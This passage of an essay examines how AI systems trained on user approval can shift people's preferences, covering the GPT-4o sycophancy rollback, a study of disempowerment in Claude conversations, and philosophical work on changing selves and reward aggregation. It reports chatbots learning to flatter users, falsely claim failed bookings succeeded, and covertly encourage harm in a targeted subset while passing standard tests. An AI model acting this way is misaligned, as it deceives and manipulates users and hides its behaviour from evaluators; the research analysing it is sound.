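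Hindsight feedback has some of the appeal of final reward, because the person judges after finding out what happened. It also removes one way of manipulating the later judgment. The simulation determines whether the television has 8K resolution regardless of what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by lying about it. But if the chatbot persuaded shoppers that resolution didn't matter, they might be satisfied with an ordinary television both before and after it arrived. An experiment that assigns people their preferences can't detect this influence.

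### Approval in the moment

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users had appeared to like the new version, but OpenAI had to start rolling it back on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

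The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a trial with a small number of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response.

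In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that statement to 29 April.

The incident shows that a major developer came to regard users' approval in the moment as a poor guide. It is weaker evidence that individual users changed their minds. OpenAI published no ratings from the same people before and after, and the people who liked the model in the trial may not be the ones who later objected to it. We therefore can't tell whether anyone's beliefs, moods or preferences changed.

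The proposed remedy would move training from something like myopic reward towards real-time or final reward, depending on when the company measured satisfaction. It would therefore give the AI an incentive, as those objectives do, to make users easier to satisfy.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence about what users approve of. The researchers, from Anthropic and elsewhere, studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, and looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone: by leaving them with false beliefs (reality distortion), by leading them to value judgements that are not authentically their own (value judgement distortion), or by leading them to act against their values (action distortion).

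They used AI classifiers to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They mostly measured the potential for distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what someone does next. Of the three kinds, severe potential was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

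They also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048 per cent of conversations, signs of action distortion in 0.018 per cent, and no signs of value judgement distortion.

Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had actually made inauthentic value judgements or acted against their values.

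These figures compare different conversations, not the same person at two times, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so they don't establish that people approve at first and regret it later. The classifiers also used expressions of regret as signs that distortion had occurred, and it's unsurprising that people who told Claude they regretted following its advice gave it lower ratings. Someone who came to regret it a month later but never returned to the conversation would still count as satisfied.

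The individual patterns show more clearly what had changed. In the group showing reality distortion, some users came to believe that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and some sent confrontational messages or ended relationships as a result. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. These cases are the nearest real parallel to Bob in these studies, although they involve a change of belief, which may well change what someone wants. They also show why a lack of regret is weak evidence that a conversation did no harm, since a person who still holds a belief has no reason to regret adopting it.

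In the group showing action distortion, users sent messages that Claude had drafted to partners and relatives, and often regretted it immediately. The researchers' summary, which avoids verbatim quotes to protect users' privacy, includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users thought they had acted against values they already held, and were not reporting new ones.

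Value judgement distortion would come closest to a change of preference. The December sample contained no detectable cases, but the classifiers flagged some among the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues caution that their method detects distortion only when someone recognises it within the same conversation, and that people can take years to notice such a change in themselves. Their definition also assumes that some values are authentically a person's own, and anyone who accepts this already has a reason to favour one self over another.

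The researchers also tested whether a preference model, which stands in for human preferences during training, would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies and had the model choose the best of up to 32 candidates. This changed the rate of disempowering replies little. The model therefore had no strong bias towards the kind of conversations users had approved of, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

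### Systems that learn to influence their judges

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when developers train a chatbot directly on users' ratings. The researchers used language models to simulate users who wanted therapy, a booking, advice about a risky decision or a conversation about politics. They repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from these users and retrained the chatbot on the ratings.

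The chatbot began as a safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B that behaved well in almost all of these situations. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging therapy users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded. Harmful behaviour increased similarly in other models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In one variant, only 2 per cent of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and gave such encouragement only to them, while everyone else got appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data sometimes made the problem subtler. The booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but learned to talk people out of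 booking instead.

These behaviours exploit the judge in different ways. The booking assistant gives users a false belief. The therapy chatbot exploits a disposition to reward encouragement that the researchers had already given some users, so it doesn't need to change anyone. The advice scenario is closer to Bob's case. A simulated user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they try it, they enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

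Even there, the higher ratings follow a pleasant experience, so they look more like a change of mood than a lasting change of preference. Williams and colleagues also call this scenario unrealistic. Their experiments show that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such a reaction if people have it, but not how many real people do.

OpenAI's withdrawn update and the ratings of Claude conversations are consistent with parts of this account, but neither shows that training on feedback taught a deployed system to target particular people. The experiments also provide little evidence about long-term influence, because training over as many as ten steps was unstable and produced no more harmful behaviour than training over one or two.

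*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier simulation that models preference change directly. It represents each user's preferences as an angle on a circle. Users start near 130° and gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy. The researchers made users' choices more predictable in certain regions of the circle, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting users' preferences into those regions.

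They then scored each recommender's choices by users' preferences at the time, by users' initial preferences, and by the preferences users would have developed from random recommendations. These scores correspond roughly to real-time, initial and natural-shifts reward, with random recommendations as the baseline for natural shifts.

| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic recommender | Long-horizon recommender | Long-horizon recommender with penalty |
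|---|---|---|---|
| Those at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Of the three recommenders, the ordinary long-horizon one is the best by users' preferences at the time and the worst by the other two measures. The version with a penalty, which the researchers trained to do well on all three measures together, has the opposite rankings.

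The argument depends on disagreements like this one, in which the users' preferences change and the change reverses which recommender comes out best. But the researchers wrote the change into the simulated users and chose conditions in which a long-horizon system would do better by causing it. The results therefore show what follows if people change in this way, but they don't show whether people actually do.

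Carroll and colleagues also asked whether a company could detect such shifts from its own records. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, and used it to estimate the recommenders' scores. The model correctly ranked the recommender with the penalty above the one without on the sum of the three measures. But it overestimated how well the one without scored by users' initial preferences, giving 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. The method also assumes a known link between preferences and choices, and nobody can observe real users' preferences directly to check that link.

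### Valuing Facebook after a month away

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) ran a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Deactivation made people less politically polarised and less informed about the news. They spent more time watching television alone and socialising with friends and family, and their subjective well-being improved.

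Deactivating Facebook also led people to value it less and use it much less after the experiment ended. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual measures may therefore overstate Facebook's consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

Because the assignment was random, the lower valuations can't be explained by differences between people who choose to leave Facebook and people who stay. How much people value the service depends partly on whether they have recently been using it, which matters for any objective that measures success by the user's current valuation. However, participants lost access to the whole service, including messages and friends' posts, so the result does not isolate the effect of the recommendation algorithm.

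The reason for the lower valuations is less clear. People may have learned that life without Facebook was better than they expected, which would be a change of belief. Or their habit may have weakened, so that they no longer wanted to spend their evenings the same way. Higher well-being could also have affected their answers, although the lasting fall in use suggests that a passing mood was not the only cause.

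We also can't tell from the difference which valuation to use. The people who had taken a month off had recently lived both with and without Facebook, which is a reason to trust their valuations. But they had also lost touch with some of the news, which someone who values Facebook for keeping up with events might consider a loss. An economist who used their valuations would estimate Facebook's benefits to be lower than if he or she used those of people who had stayed. Choosing between the estimates requires deciding whether people are better placed to value Facebook after a month off or while still using it, and the experiment was not designed to settle that.

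### Following the same people over time

Research on sustained AI use has so far focused on outcomes other than changes in what people want. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials from 2025, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, that found no discernible long-term benefits to psychosocial health or well-being. This result doesn't show how much, if at all, people's preferences changed, because preferences can change without making people happier.

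Other experiments they cite come closer to the question. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions in the finished text. The writers may have changed their minds, or they may just have accepted convenient suggestions. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict. These people may have come to value the relationship less, but they could equally have formed a new belief about who was to blame.

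To detect rival selves, a study would ask people before, during and after several months of using an assistant to rank the same set of ways it might treat them. The set would include ways of treating them at other times, to capture now-for-then preferences, meaning what people want now for another time. With rankings, the study would not have to compare scores given at different times. A randomly chosen group who don't use the assistant would show how people's rankings change without it.

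The researchers would also need to separate preferences from moods and beliefs. They could reduce the effect of mood by asking on several days. Beliefs would be harder to separate, especially for the people who had changed most. If someone has come to trust the chatbot over every other source, showing them the facts may not change their mind, and the researchers could not easily tell a stubborn false belief from a new value.

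## Whether one true set of values lies behind the changes

Premise 5 of the argument is that when a person's successive selves conflict, nothing in the person's preferences settles which self should lose. Someone could reject this premise by holding that the person has a single standard all along and that the selves only appear to disagree. A designer who knew that standard could apply it at every step without favouring any self. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) examines three such proposals. He thinks two handle some cases correctly, but he rejects all three as general solutions and prefers a weighted average of the selves' values.

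### An unchanging utility function

Suppose that on Monday a friend offers to bring you ice cream on Friday. On Mondays you enjoy lemon sorbet more than dark chocolate, but by Friday your taste always reverses. You should ask for chocolate. The natural explanation, which Pettigrew accepts, is that you value the pleasure of eating equally on both days, and only the flavour that provides it changes. Similarly, someone might prefer £10 to $10 on Monday and $10 to £10 on Friday because the exchange rate has moved, but they have valued purchasing power throughout.

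According to the first proposal, every apparent change of values is like this. Pettigrew tests it on Aneri, who is choosing between careers as a police officer and a conservation officer. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her now. But people tend to adopt the values of their workplace, and in the police she would come to value conformity much more. It is hard to say what she values all along, but Pettigrew's best suggestion is that she always values getting what she endorses at the time. To evaluate a career, she would judge how far each moment of it gives her what she endorses at that moment, then combine the results, perhaps by adding them up.

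If she adds them up, the result is real-time reward. Pettigrew calls the method "admirably democratic" towards Aneri's different selves, but he raises two objections to it that also apply to real-time reward.

One problem with this method is that it puts too much emphasis on satisfaction in the moment. Chinara wants to have written a novel. While she is writing, she will care a lot about having a finished book and very little about having half of one. Once she finishes, she will stop caring. She will never have what she wants at the time she wants it, so the method gives her no reason to start. Yet it seems rational to work towards something you value now, even if you will value it less when you get it.

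The other objection is that the method makes it too easy to justify changing someone's values. Pettigrew supposes that police work would suit the later Aneri very slightly better than conservation would suit the present one. Under the method, she must then join the police, however much it changes her. He asks what it would mean to value something if you would accept any change in your values in order to satisfy the new ones better.

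The proposal still works for ice cream, and an assistant that orders someone's food could reasonably rely on it. Many changes in what people ask for don't require choosing between selves, because all the selves want the same thing, such as to enjoy their dinner. The proposal fails where people care about something other than their own satisfaction, as Chinara does.

### Preferences about preferences

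Some people wish they had different preferences. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything he does, but he wishes he valued it a little less and frivolity a little more. If he spent more time with his friend Gail, who has the balance he admires, he would probably come to share it. Pettigrew agrees that Giang's wish is a good guide to what he should do.

The second proposal extends this to every case. It gives each person a second-order utility function, which measures how much they value having each possible set of ordinary preferences. These preferences about preferences are also called meta-preferences. Under this proposal, people should try to acquire the ordinary preferences they would most like to have. Carroll and colleagues think that letting reward functions score changes of cognitive state could make it clearer which influence a person regards as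 legitimate.

Adding these scores to Bob's case would probably not settle it. Natural Bob would score becoming a conspiracy theorist very low, while influenced Bob might be glad that he had "woken up" and dread going back. Pettigrew makes the same point about parenthood. Someone may be happy to prefer a child-free life, then become a parent and be happy to prefer parenthood. The designer would then have to choose between the earlier and later selves' second-order preferences. Third-order preferences would help only if they stayed the same, and few people have preferences of any higher order.

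Even when second-order preferences are stable, Pettigrew sees no principled reason why they should prevail over first-order ones. Someone who believes that the temperature is below 15°C but denies that it is below 30°C is inconsistent, and could fix this by giving up either opinion. Similarly, someone who loves reality television but wishes they preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by learning to prefer Handel or by giving up the wish.

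A defender might reply that second-order preferences deserve priority because they come from reflection. Pettigrew grants that reflection can expose irrational preferences, such as circular ones. But he asks whether, if someone's values are already rational, we should judge any improvement by the old values or the new ones. This is a good objection to giving second-order preferences automatic authority, though they can still be useful evidence. If tired Diana and energised Diana would both rather be someone who exercises, they share a preference that we would miss by looking only at their opposite scores for nudging.

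### One correct utility function

People often describe a change of values as a discovery. New parents say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. According to the third proposal, they are literally right. There is one objectively correct utility function, nobody is certain what it is, and what people value at any time reflects what they then believe about it. Let $OU$ be a function that might be the correct one, and $P(OU)$ the person's confidence that it is. The value they place on an outcome $x$ is then

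$$U(x)=\sum_{OU}P(OU)\,OU(x)$$

Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. She thinks two utility functions are equally likely to be correct. Both give civilian life a value of 5, but one gives a soldier's life 9 and the other gives it 1. Whatever she decides, she expects to be 90 per cent confident in one of these functions by 30, and she thinks each is equally likely to be the one she favours.

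| | Confidence that soldiering is worth 9 | Value of enlisting | Value of not enlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effie at 20 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she comes to admire soldiering | 90% | 8.2 | 5 |
| Effie at 30, if she comes to disapprove of it | 10% | 1.8 | 5 |

The value that Effie now places on enlisting is the average of the values she may place on it later. She can therefore decide by her present values or by those she expects to have, and the answer will be the same. (Pettigrew's 2018 draft gives the older Effies' values for not enlisting as 1.8 and 8.2, which doesn't fit the utilities he states, but these also average 5.)

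He proves that this agreement holds for anyone who meets two conditions. Their present confidence in any claim must equal the confidence they expect to have in it later (the Reflection Principle). Their beliefs about which utility function is correct must also be independent of their beliefs about the state of the world.

It can be reasonable to violate the Reflection Principle. Someone who has just taken magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will feel sure they are floating in outer space, but they shouldn't believe it now. Fernando has to decide whether to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that when he retires he will want to give the money to his children. If he thinks this change will be irrational, he can ignore it. The problem is harder for his partner, Franklin, who expects to switch from preferring health charities to preferring educational ones, and thinks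 that both views and the change between them are reasonable. He can't dismiss his later self, but he doesn't have to simply adopt its opinion.

If there is one correct utility function, Franklin should treat his later opinion as evidence about it. How much he should change his mind depends on how reliable he expects that opinion to be. Pettigrew borrows an example in which ten people assess the same evidence. Nine of them always agree and are always right, but nobody can predict which one will differ. If you are one of the ten, you should be 90 per cent confident in your conclusion. Your confidence should fall to 50 per cent if a randomly chosen colleague disagrees, and rise to 100 per cent if the colleague agrees.

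This proposal would change what it means to favour a self. If both Bobs are trying to find out the same thing, a designer who follows natural Bob is treating him as the more reliable source. Influenced Bob could say the designer was mistaken, but not unfair. Pettigrew draws this contrast between beliefs, which share the goal of truth, and values, which on the ordinary view do not.

Pettigrew nevertheless rejects the proposal because it needs too many objective facts about value. He accepts that there are some, for example that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger. But a complete solution would also need facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity, or studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and exactly how much better. He finds it extremely implausible that such facts exist.

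His objection is convincing against a theory meant to settle every conflict, but it doesn't rule out one that settles a few. For example, someone who thinks it is objectively bad to live by a delusion can side with natural Bob without having any opinion about physics and music.

### Idealised selves and privileged reward

A person might also have a single standard that none of their actual selves has reached. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that we evaluate things as an ideal observer would, someone who knows and perceives everything. Richard Brandt later described a more human version, who is fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related goal for AI, "coherent extrapolated volition", which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He was writing about humanity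 as a whole, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same reasoning can apply to one person.

They doubt that a designer could ever obtain such a standard. One way would be to correct the feedback people give, but this requires knowing which parts of it are mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observing someone's behaviour is not enough to know this, even with a bias towards simpler explanations. The same behaviour could come from someone pursuing their preferences or systematically frustrating them. The other way would be to put the person into the ideal state and ask them, but nobody can be made omniscient.

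The designer also has to decide which self to idealise, since natural Bob and influenced Bob may wish to be different people. If their idealised versions still disagreed, the designer would again have to choose between the two selves. Idealisation would resolve the conflict if the two versions agreed because influenced Bob would drop the conspiracy theories once he knew the facts.

An objective based on an idealised self is a form of what Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward. It treats one cognitive state, $\theta^*$, as correct and uses it to score every step, just as initial reward uses $\theta_0$.

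Privileged reward makes $\theta^*$ a dictator. But if no policy could bring $\theta^*$ about, the dictator isn't one of the person's temporal selves, and every self who exists has a weight of zero. Natural Bob may still get what he wants, because the ideal self happens to agree with him. Privileged reward can therefore deny authority to all of someone's temporal selves, so it is a counterexample to the claim that every objective gives one of them special authority.

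Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective if $\theta^*$ leads to good behaviour. However, choosing the right standard does not ensure that the person will come to share it. In their example, a man always drinks one unit of water less than he aims to. If the designer privileges the self who wants two units, the best policy is to make him aim for three, and if the designer privileges the self who wants three, it is to make him aim for four. In both cases the system serves the privileged self by giving the man a different aim from that self's.

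This happens because $R_{\theta^*}$ scores how much he drinks, not how much he wants to. An idealised self could have the same effect. An ideal version of Derek might judge that great poetry is worth an unhappy life, and the assistant would then turn Derek into someone who hates writing and is less like his ideal self than before. Letting $\theta^*$ score changes of cognitive state could prevent this, but the designer would have to know what the ideal self thinks of each change.

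### Writing everything as one reward function

A designer could perhaps find a single standard by treating what Bob wants as one more fact about the world, just as a delivery robot's reward function can depend on whether it is raining. The state would become $(s_t,\theta_t)$, and a single reward function would apply throughout.

But this function would still need a rule for whose scores to use at each step. Carroll and colleagues conclude that such a model amounts to real-time reward if the designer uses whichever $\theta$ is current, and otherwise leaves the choice of objective open.

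Their Theorem 2 makes the point general. Let $\xi$ be a whole course of events, including every state, action and cognitive state, and let $U(\xi)$ be any rule that gives it a score. The theorem states that there is always an ordinary MDP with the same optimal policies. To build it, they first expand the state so that it records everything that has happened:

$$\dot s_t=(s_0,\theta_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,\theta_t)$$

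They then set the reward to zero at every step except the last, when the system receives $U(\xi)$. The last state contains the full history, so the score can be calculated from it. Each course of events earns the same total as under the original rule, so the same policies are optimal.

In Bob's three-step case, constant inaction would earn 30 at the end whether the designer had chosen initial, final or real-time reward. Constant influence would earn −300, 300 or 100 respectively. These are three ordinary MDPs, each with a single reward function, but their optimal policies are not all the same. The construction also works for an absurd rule that gives a point for every step Bob spends as a conspiracy theorist. Since it works for any $U$, it gives no reason to prefer one $U$ over another. The designer's ability to write down a single objective therefore doesn't show that the person had a single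 standard.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD, because neither simply gives each course of events a score. Constrained real-time reward limits the probabilities of different sequences of selves, and ParetoUD compares policies on several scales at once.

### What Bob and Diana show

Bob's case and Diana's have the same mathematical structure, but many people would side with natural Bob against the conspiracy theories and with energised Diana in favour of exercise. Carroll and colleagues use this pair to support their Claim 1, that even if there is one right way to act in an ambiguous case, the case's mathematical structure may not be enough to identify it.

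A rule that uses only the structure must treat exposure and nudging alike. Initial, final and real-time reward are all such rules, so if exposure is wrong and nudging is right, each of them gets at least one case wrong.

Carroll and colleagues then go further. They imagine a combined environment in which the system starts at random in either Bob's case or Diana's, and they write that any choice of $U(\xi)$ will necessarily lead to incorrect behaviour in at least one of them. This is too strong. By their own definition, $U$ can depend on the states and cognitive states that occur, and their formal descriptions give Bob's and Diana's cognitive states different names. So a designer could use this rule:

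$$U^*(\xi)=\begin{cases}\sum_t R_{\text{natural}}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) & \text{if the person is Bob}\\[4pt] \sum_t R_{\text{energised}}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) & \text{if the person is Diana}\end{cases}$$

Over three steps, the best policy with Bob is inaction, which earns a reward of 30, and the best policy with Diana is constant nudging, which earns 300. The system therefore does what seems intuitively right in both cases. It would fail only if it couldn't tell which of them it was dealing with, but a human adviser would fail then too.

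Carroll and colleagues come close to conceding this. In Claim 1, they say only that the right behaviour "may not be identifiable" from structure alone, and they give a "generic" objective as an example. They also accept that the result depends partly on an incomplete description, and that for simple examples a designer can easily choose an objective to fit. But they argue that, in practice, nobody could do this by hand for every case an open-ended system will meet. A social media feed may affect someone's hobbies, travel plans and political party, and a designer would need to decide which of these changes resemble Bob's and which resemble Diana's. The difficulty of anticipating all these cases is serious, but it doesn't show that no suitable objective exists.

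The opposite intuitions are also less secure than the argument requires. Carroll and colleagues adopt them for the sake of argument and warn that nudging Diana against her wishes could be paternalistic. They rate leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and constant nudging as hard to assess. By those ratings, a rule that always recommended inaction would do tolerably well in both cases.

The rule $U^*$ follows the earlier self in Bob's case and the later self in Diana's. One self still prevails in each case, but the designer has not favoured either position in time. The choice between the selves depends on what the change consists of, which is a separate question from when to evaluate the reward.

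### Standards other than preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, which Micah Carroll co-wrote, argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles rather than answer to preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and adapt them to whatever is available. Someone in an oppressive or addictive environment may come to want what it offers, so their approval is poor evidence that it is good for them. The paper accepts that maximising a learned reward can be appropriate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, but holds that a system that helps someone with many parts of life over a long period should follow the standards of a good assistant. It also argues that everyone with a stake in a system should help to negotiate its standards.

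The standards people expect of a role could justify treating Bob and Diana differently without ranking their temporal selves. People expect a personal trainer to push them when they are tired, but they generally don't expect a news service to show them falsehoods. A designer who followed these expectations would nudge Diana within limits and leave Bob alone.

Alice's case is harder because an AI assistant's role is too new to have a settled rule about this. A waiter would bring her the fast food, but a friend who had promised to help her eat well might argue with her first. The people negotiating the standard would have to decide how much an earlier request should count. If they decided that the latest instruction always prevails, the system would favour the present Alice over the earlier one, even if they chose that rule for another reason, such as that people need to be able to correct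 their assistants.

Carroll and colleagues think reward functions can also represent norms and rights, if the functions may depend on history. Theorem 2 supports this for any standard that can score every course of events. Their paper and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* therefore need not disagree about what a designer can write down. The dispute is over where the scores should come from, and the latter paper also doubts that people's values can always be put on one scale.

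### Aspiration

The philosopher Agnes Callard gives a different reason to listen to a later self. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. A student may take a music class because she wants to come to love classical music, though she can't yet hear most of what is good about it. She knows that her present reasons for listening are inadequate and hopes to understand better ones later. For Callard, the student is trying to become the later self who loves music, so that self has authority over her present efforts.

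Giang, who wishes to be more like Gail, could already describe to an assistant the balance he wants. But the music student can't fully specify her goal in advance, so an assistant that served only her initial preferences would leave out the main point of the class.

Aspiration could also explain the difference between Diana and Bob. If Diana hired the trainer because she wanted to become someone who enjoys exercise, then doing what energised Diana wants also respects tired Diana's aim, and wouldn't favour one self at the other's expense. Bob never tried to become a conspiracy theorist, so doing what influenced Bob wants can't be justified in this way.

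But much preference change involves no aspiration. Franklin isn't striving to care more about education than health, and most people don't set out to acquire the tastes they have at fifty. Aspirations can also go wrong. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he took it up. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, knows that writing her novel will give her the better judgement an aspiring writer hopes for, but will raise her standards so far that she will think the book a failure and wish she hadn't written it.

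An assistant would also need to know that the aspiration was genuine. A system trained on final reward could lead influenced Bob to describe his conversion as the end of a long search for the truth. His word alone wouldn't show that he had been searching, so the evidence would have to come from what he said and did before the system began to influence him.

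## Whether a weighted average of the selves is neutral

If no single standard lies behind a person's changing preferences, a designer could still combine the preferences themselves. Each self could score everything the AI does, and the AI could maximise a weighted average of the scores. Every self would then have some say over every step. This is the strongest candidate for a neutral objective, partly because a theorem supports it.

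### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the theorem in 1955. He was writing about societies, but *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies it to the competing interests of one individual as well. The theorem assumes that every self ranks policies by expected utility, as the selves in a DR-MDP do, and that the combined ranking has the same form. It also assumes the Pareto principle. If every self prefers one policy to another, so does the combined ranking, and if every self is indifferent, the combined ranking is too. Under these assumptions (and if the selves agree about probabilities), the combined ranking must follow a weighted sum:

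$$W(\pi)=\sum_{\theta} w_\theta\, EU_\theta(\pi)$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total score for policy $\pi$ when the self in cognitive state $\theta$ scores every step, and $w_\theta$ is that self's weight. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) describes the result as a positive linear combination of the individual utilities. The weights don't depend on the state of the world or the policy the AI follows.

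By the Pareto principle, if all the selves are indifferent between two policies, the policies' combined scores must be equal, so the combined score can depend only on the selves' own totals. If the AI tosses a fair coin to choose between two policies, each self's expected total is halfway between its totals for the two policies, and the combined score must also be halfway. The same is true, in proportion, for a biased coin. Only a weighted sum (plus a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking) behaves this way for every coin.

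The theorem does not specify the weights or how to compare one self's scores with another's. Doubling all of influenced Bob's scores leaves his ranking of policies unchanged but doubles his effect on the sum, unless the designer also halves his weight. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until the selves' scores are on a common scale.

Economists have argued about the theorem's ethical meaning ever since, as *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes, partly over fairness. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a weighted sum gives no credit for a fair procedure. If two people want a prize equally, giving it to one of them outright scores as well as tossing a coin. A designer who cared about the worse-off self might instead maximise the lower of the two Bobs' totals. The AI would then expose Bob to conspiracy theories exactly once, which gives natural Bob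 −80 and influenced Bob −100, whereas any other number of exposures leaves one of them at −190 or worse. This rule treats the two Bobs alike, but it conflicts with Harsanyi's assumption that the combined ranking follows expected utility. Impartiality between selves therefore doesn't commit a designer to averaging.

### Pettigrew's Aggregate Utility Solution

Pettigrew uses a weighted average to say how individuals should make choices that may change their values. He thinks of a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self making decisions on behalf of them all. His Aggregate Utility Solution tells the person to choose the action $a$ that maximises

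$$EU_G(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\sum_{i}\alpha_i\,U_i(a,s), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

In this formula, $s$ is a possible outcome, $P(s\mid a)$ is the present self's confidence that $s$ will happen if they choose $a$, $U_i$ measures what self $i$ values, and $\alpha_i$ is that self's weight. The inner sum gives the collective's utility for one outcome, and the outer sum averages over outcomes. Only the present self's beliefs appear because, as Burri (2022) explains in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew thinks that well-founded present beliefs will already have taken the other selves' beliefs into account.

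His adoption case shows that a future self with little weight can still determine the choice. The man now values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but as a parent he would value parenthood at 128. If he stays child-free, his values don't change, so the collective utility is 12. If he adopts, the collective utility is $8\alpha + 128(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of his present self. Adoption therefore has the higher collective utility unless $\alpha$ is at least about 0.97.

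Pettigrew argues that future selves must have some weight because the decision affects them, and he compares this to a moral duty towards other people. According to Burri, he gives more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to the present one, for example because they share more of its memories and values. A past self has a claim if the present self benefits from sacrifices it made. For example, Blandine wanted for years to be in a band but has lost all interest in music, and on the same day she receives offers to join a band and to study physics. Her earlier ambition might count if she owed her present opportunities to things she gave up when she was younger, but not merely because she held it for a long time. Pettigrew accepts that these considerations don't settle the exact weights.

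### How a fixed average differs from real-time reward

A designer could adopt $W$ as an AI's objective by listing the person's possible cognitive states and fixing a weight for each. Real-time reward also counts every self, but only for the steps that self lives through. Under the fixed average, Alice's request that her assistant refuse her unhealthy food keeps some weight after she changes her mind, because her earlier self scores the later steps too.

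If all the weights are positive, a policy that every self prefers also has a higher weighted average, whereas real-time reward can be higher for a policy that every self considers worse. The AI can't improve its score by changing which selves count, because Influenced Bob's scores have the same weight whether he exists for two steps or never exists.

Giving every self a say about every step has a drawback, however. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Erik, can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. If his present self has most of the weight and scores the trip highly, the average favours buying it even though he probably won't enjoy it. A defender of averaging could reply that Erik's present score is a mistake, since he presumably wants to enjoy the trip and can predict that he won't. That reply works for Erik, but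 not for someone who now wants something to happen when they are ninety for a reason other than enjoyment.

Because the weights don't change, maximising $W$ is the same as maximising a single reward function, the weighted average of the selves' reward functions. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat any fixed mixture as a form of privileged reward. With equal weights, the average is (10 − 100)/2 = −45 for inaction and (−100 + 100)/2 = 0 for exposure. None of Bob's actual selves gives these scores, so calling the average privileged doesn't establish that it favours one of them.

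### Why the AI can't rig a fixed average

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe precisely what it means for an AI to choose its own judge. They consider an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. In their main example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. Being a banker would earn a reward of 10 and being a doctor would earn 1. If the child knows that their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they can choose their reward function by choosing whom to ask.

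Let $h$ be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $e_\rho(h)$ be the average of the reward functions that the learning process $\rho$ might yield after that history, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the expected result,

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid \pi)\,e_\rho(h),$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and stays independent of the policy from any later point onwards. In other words, the agent can't expect to push what it learns in any particular direction.

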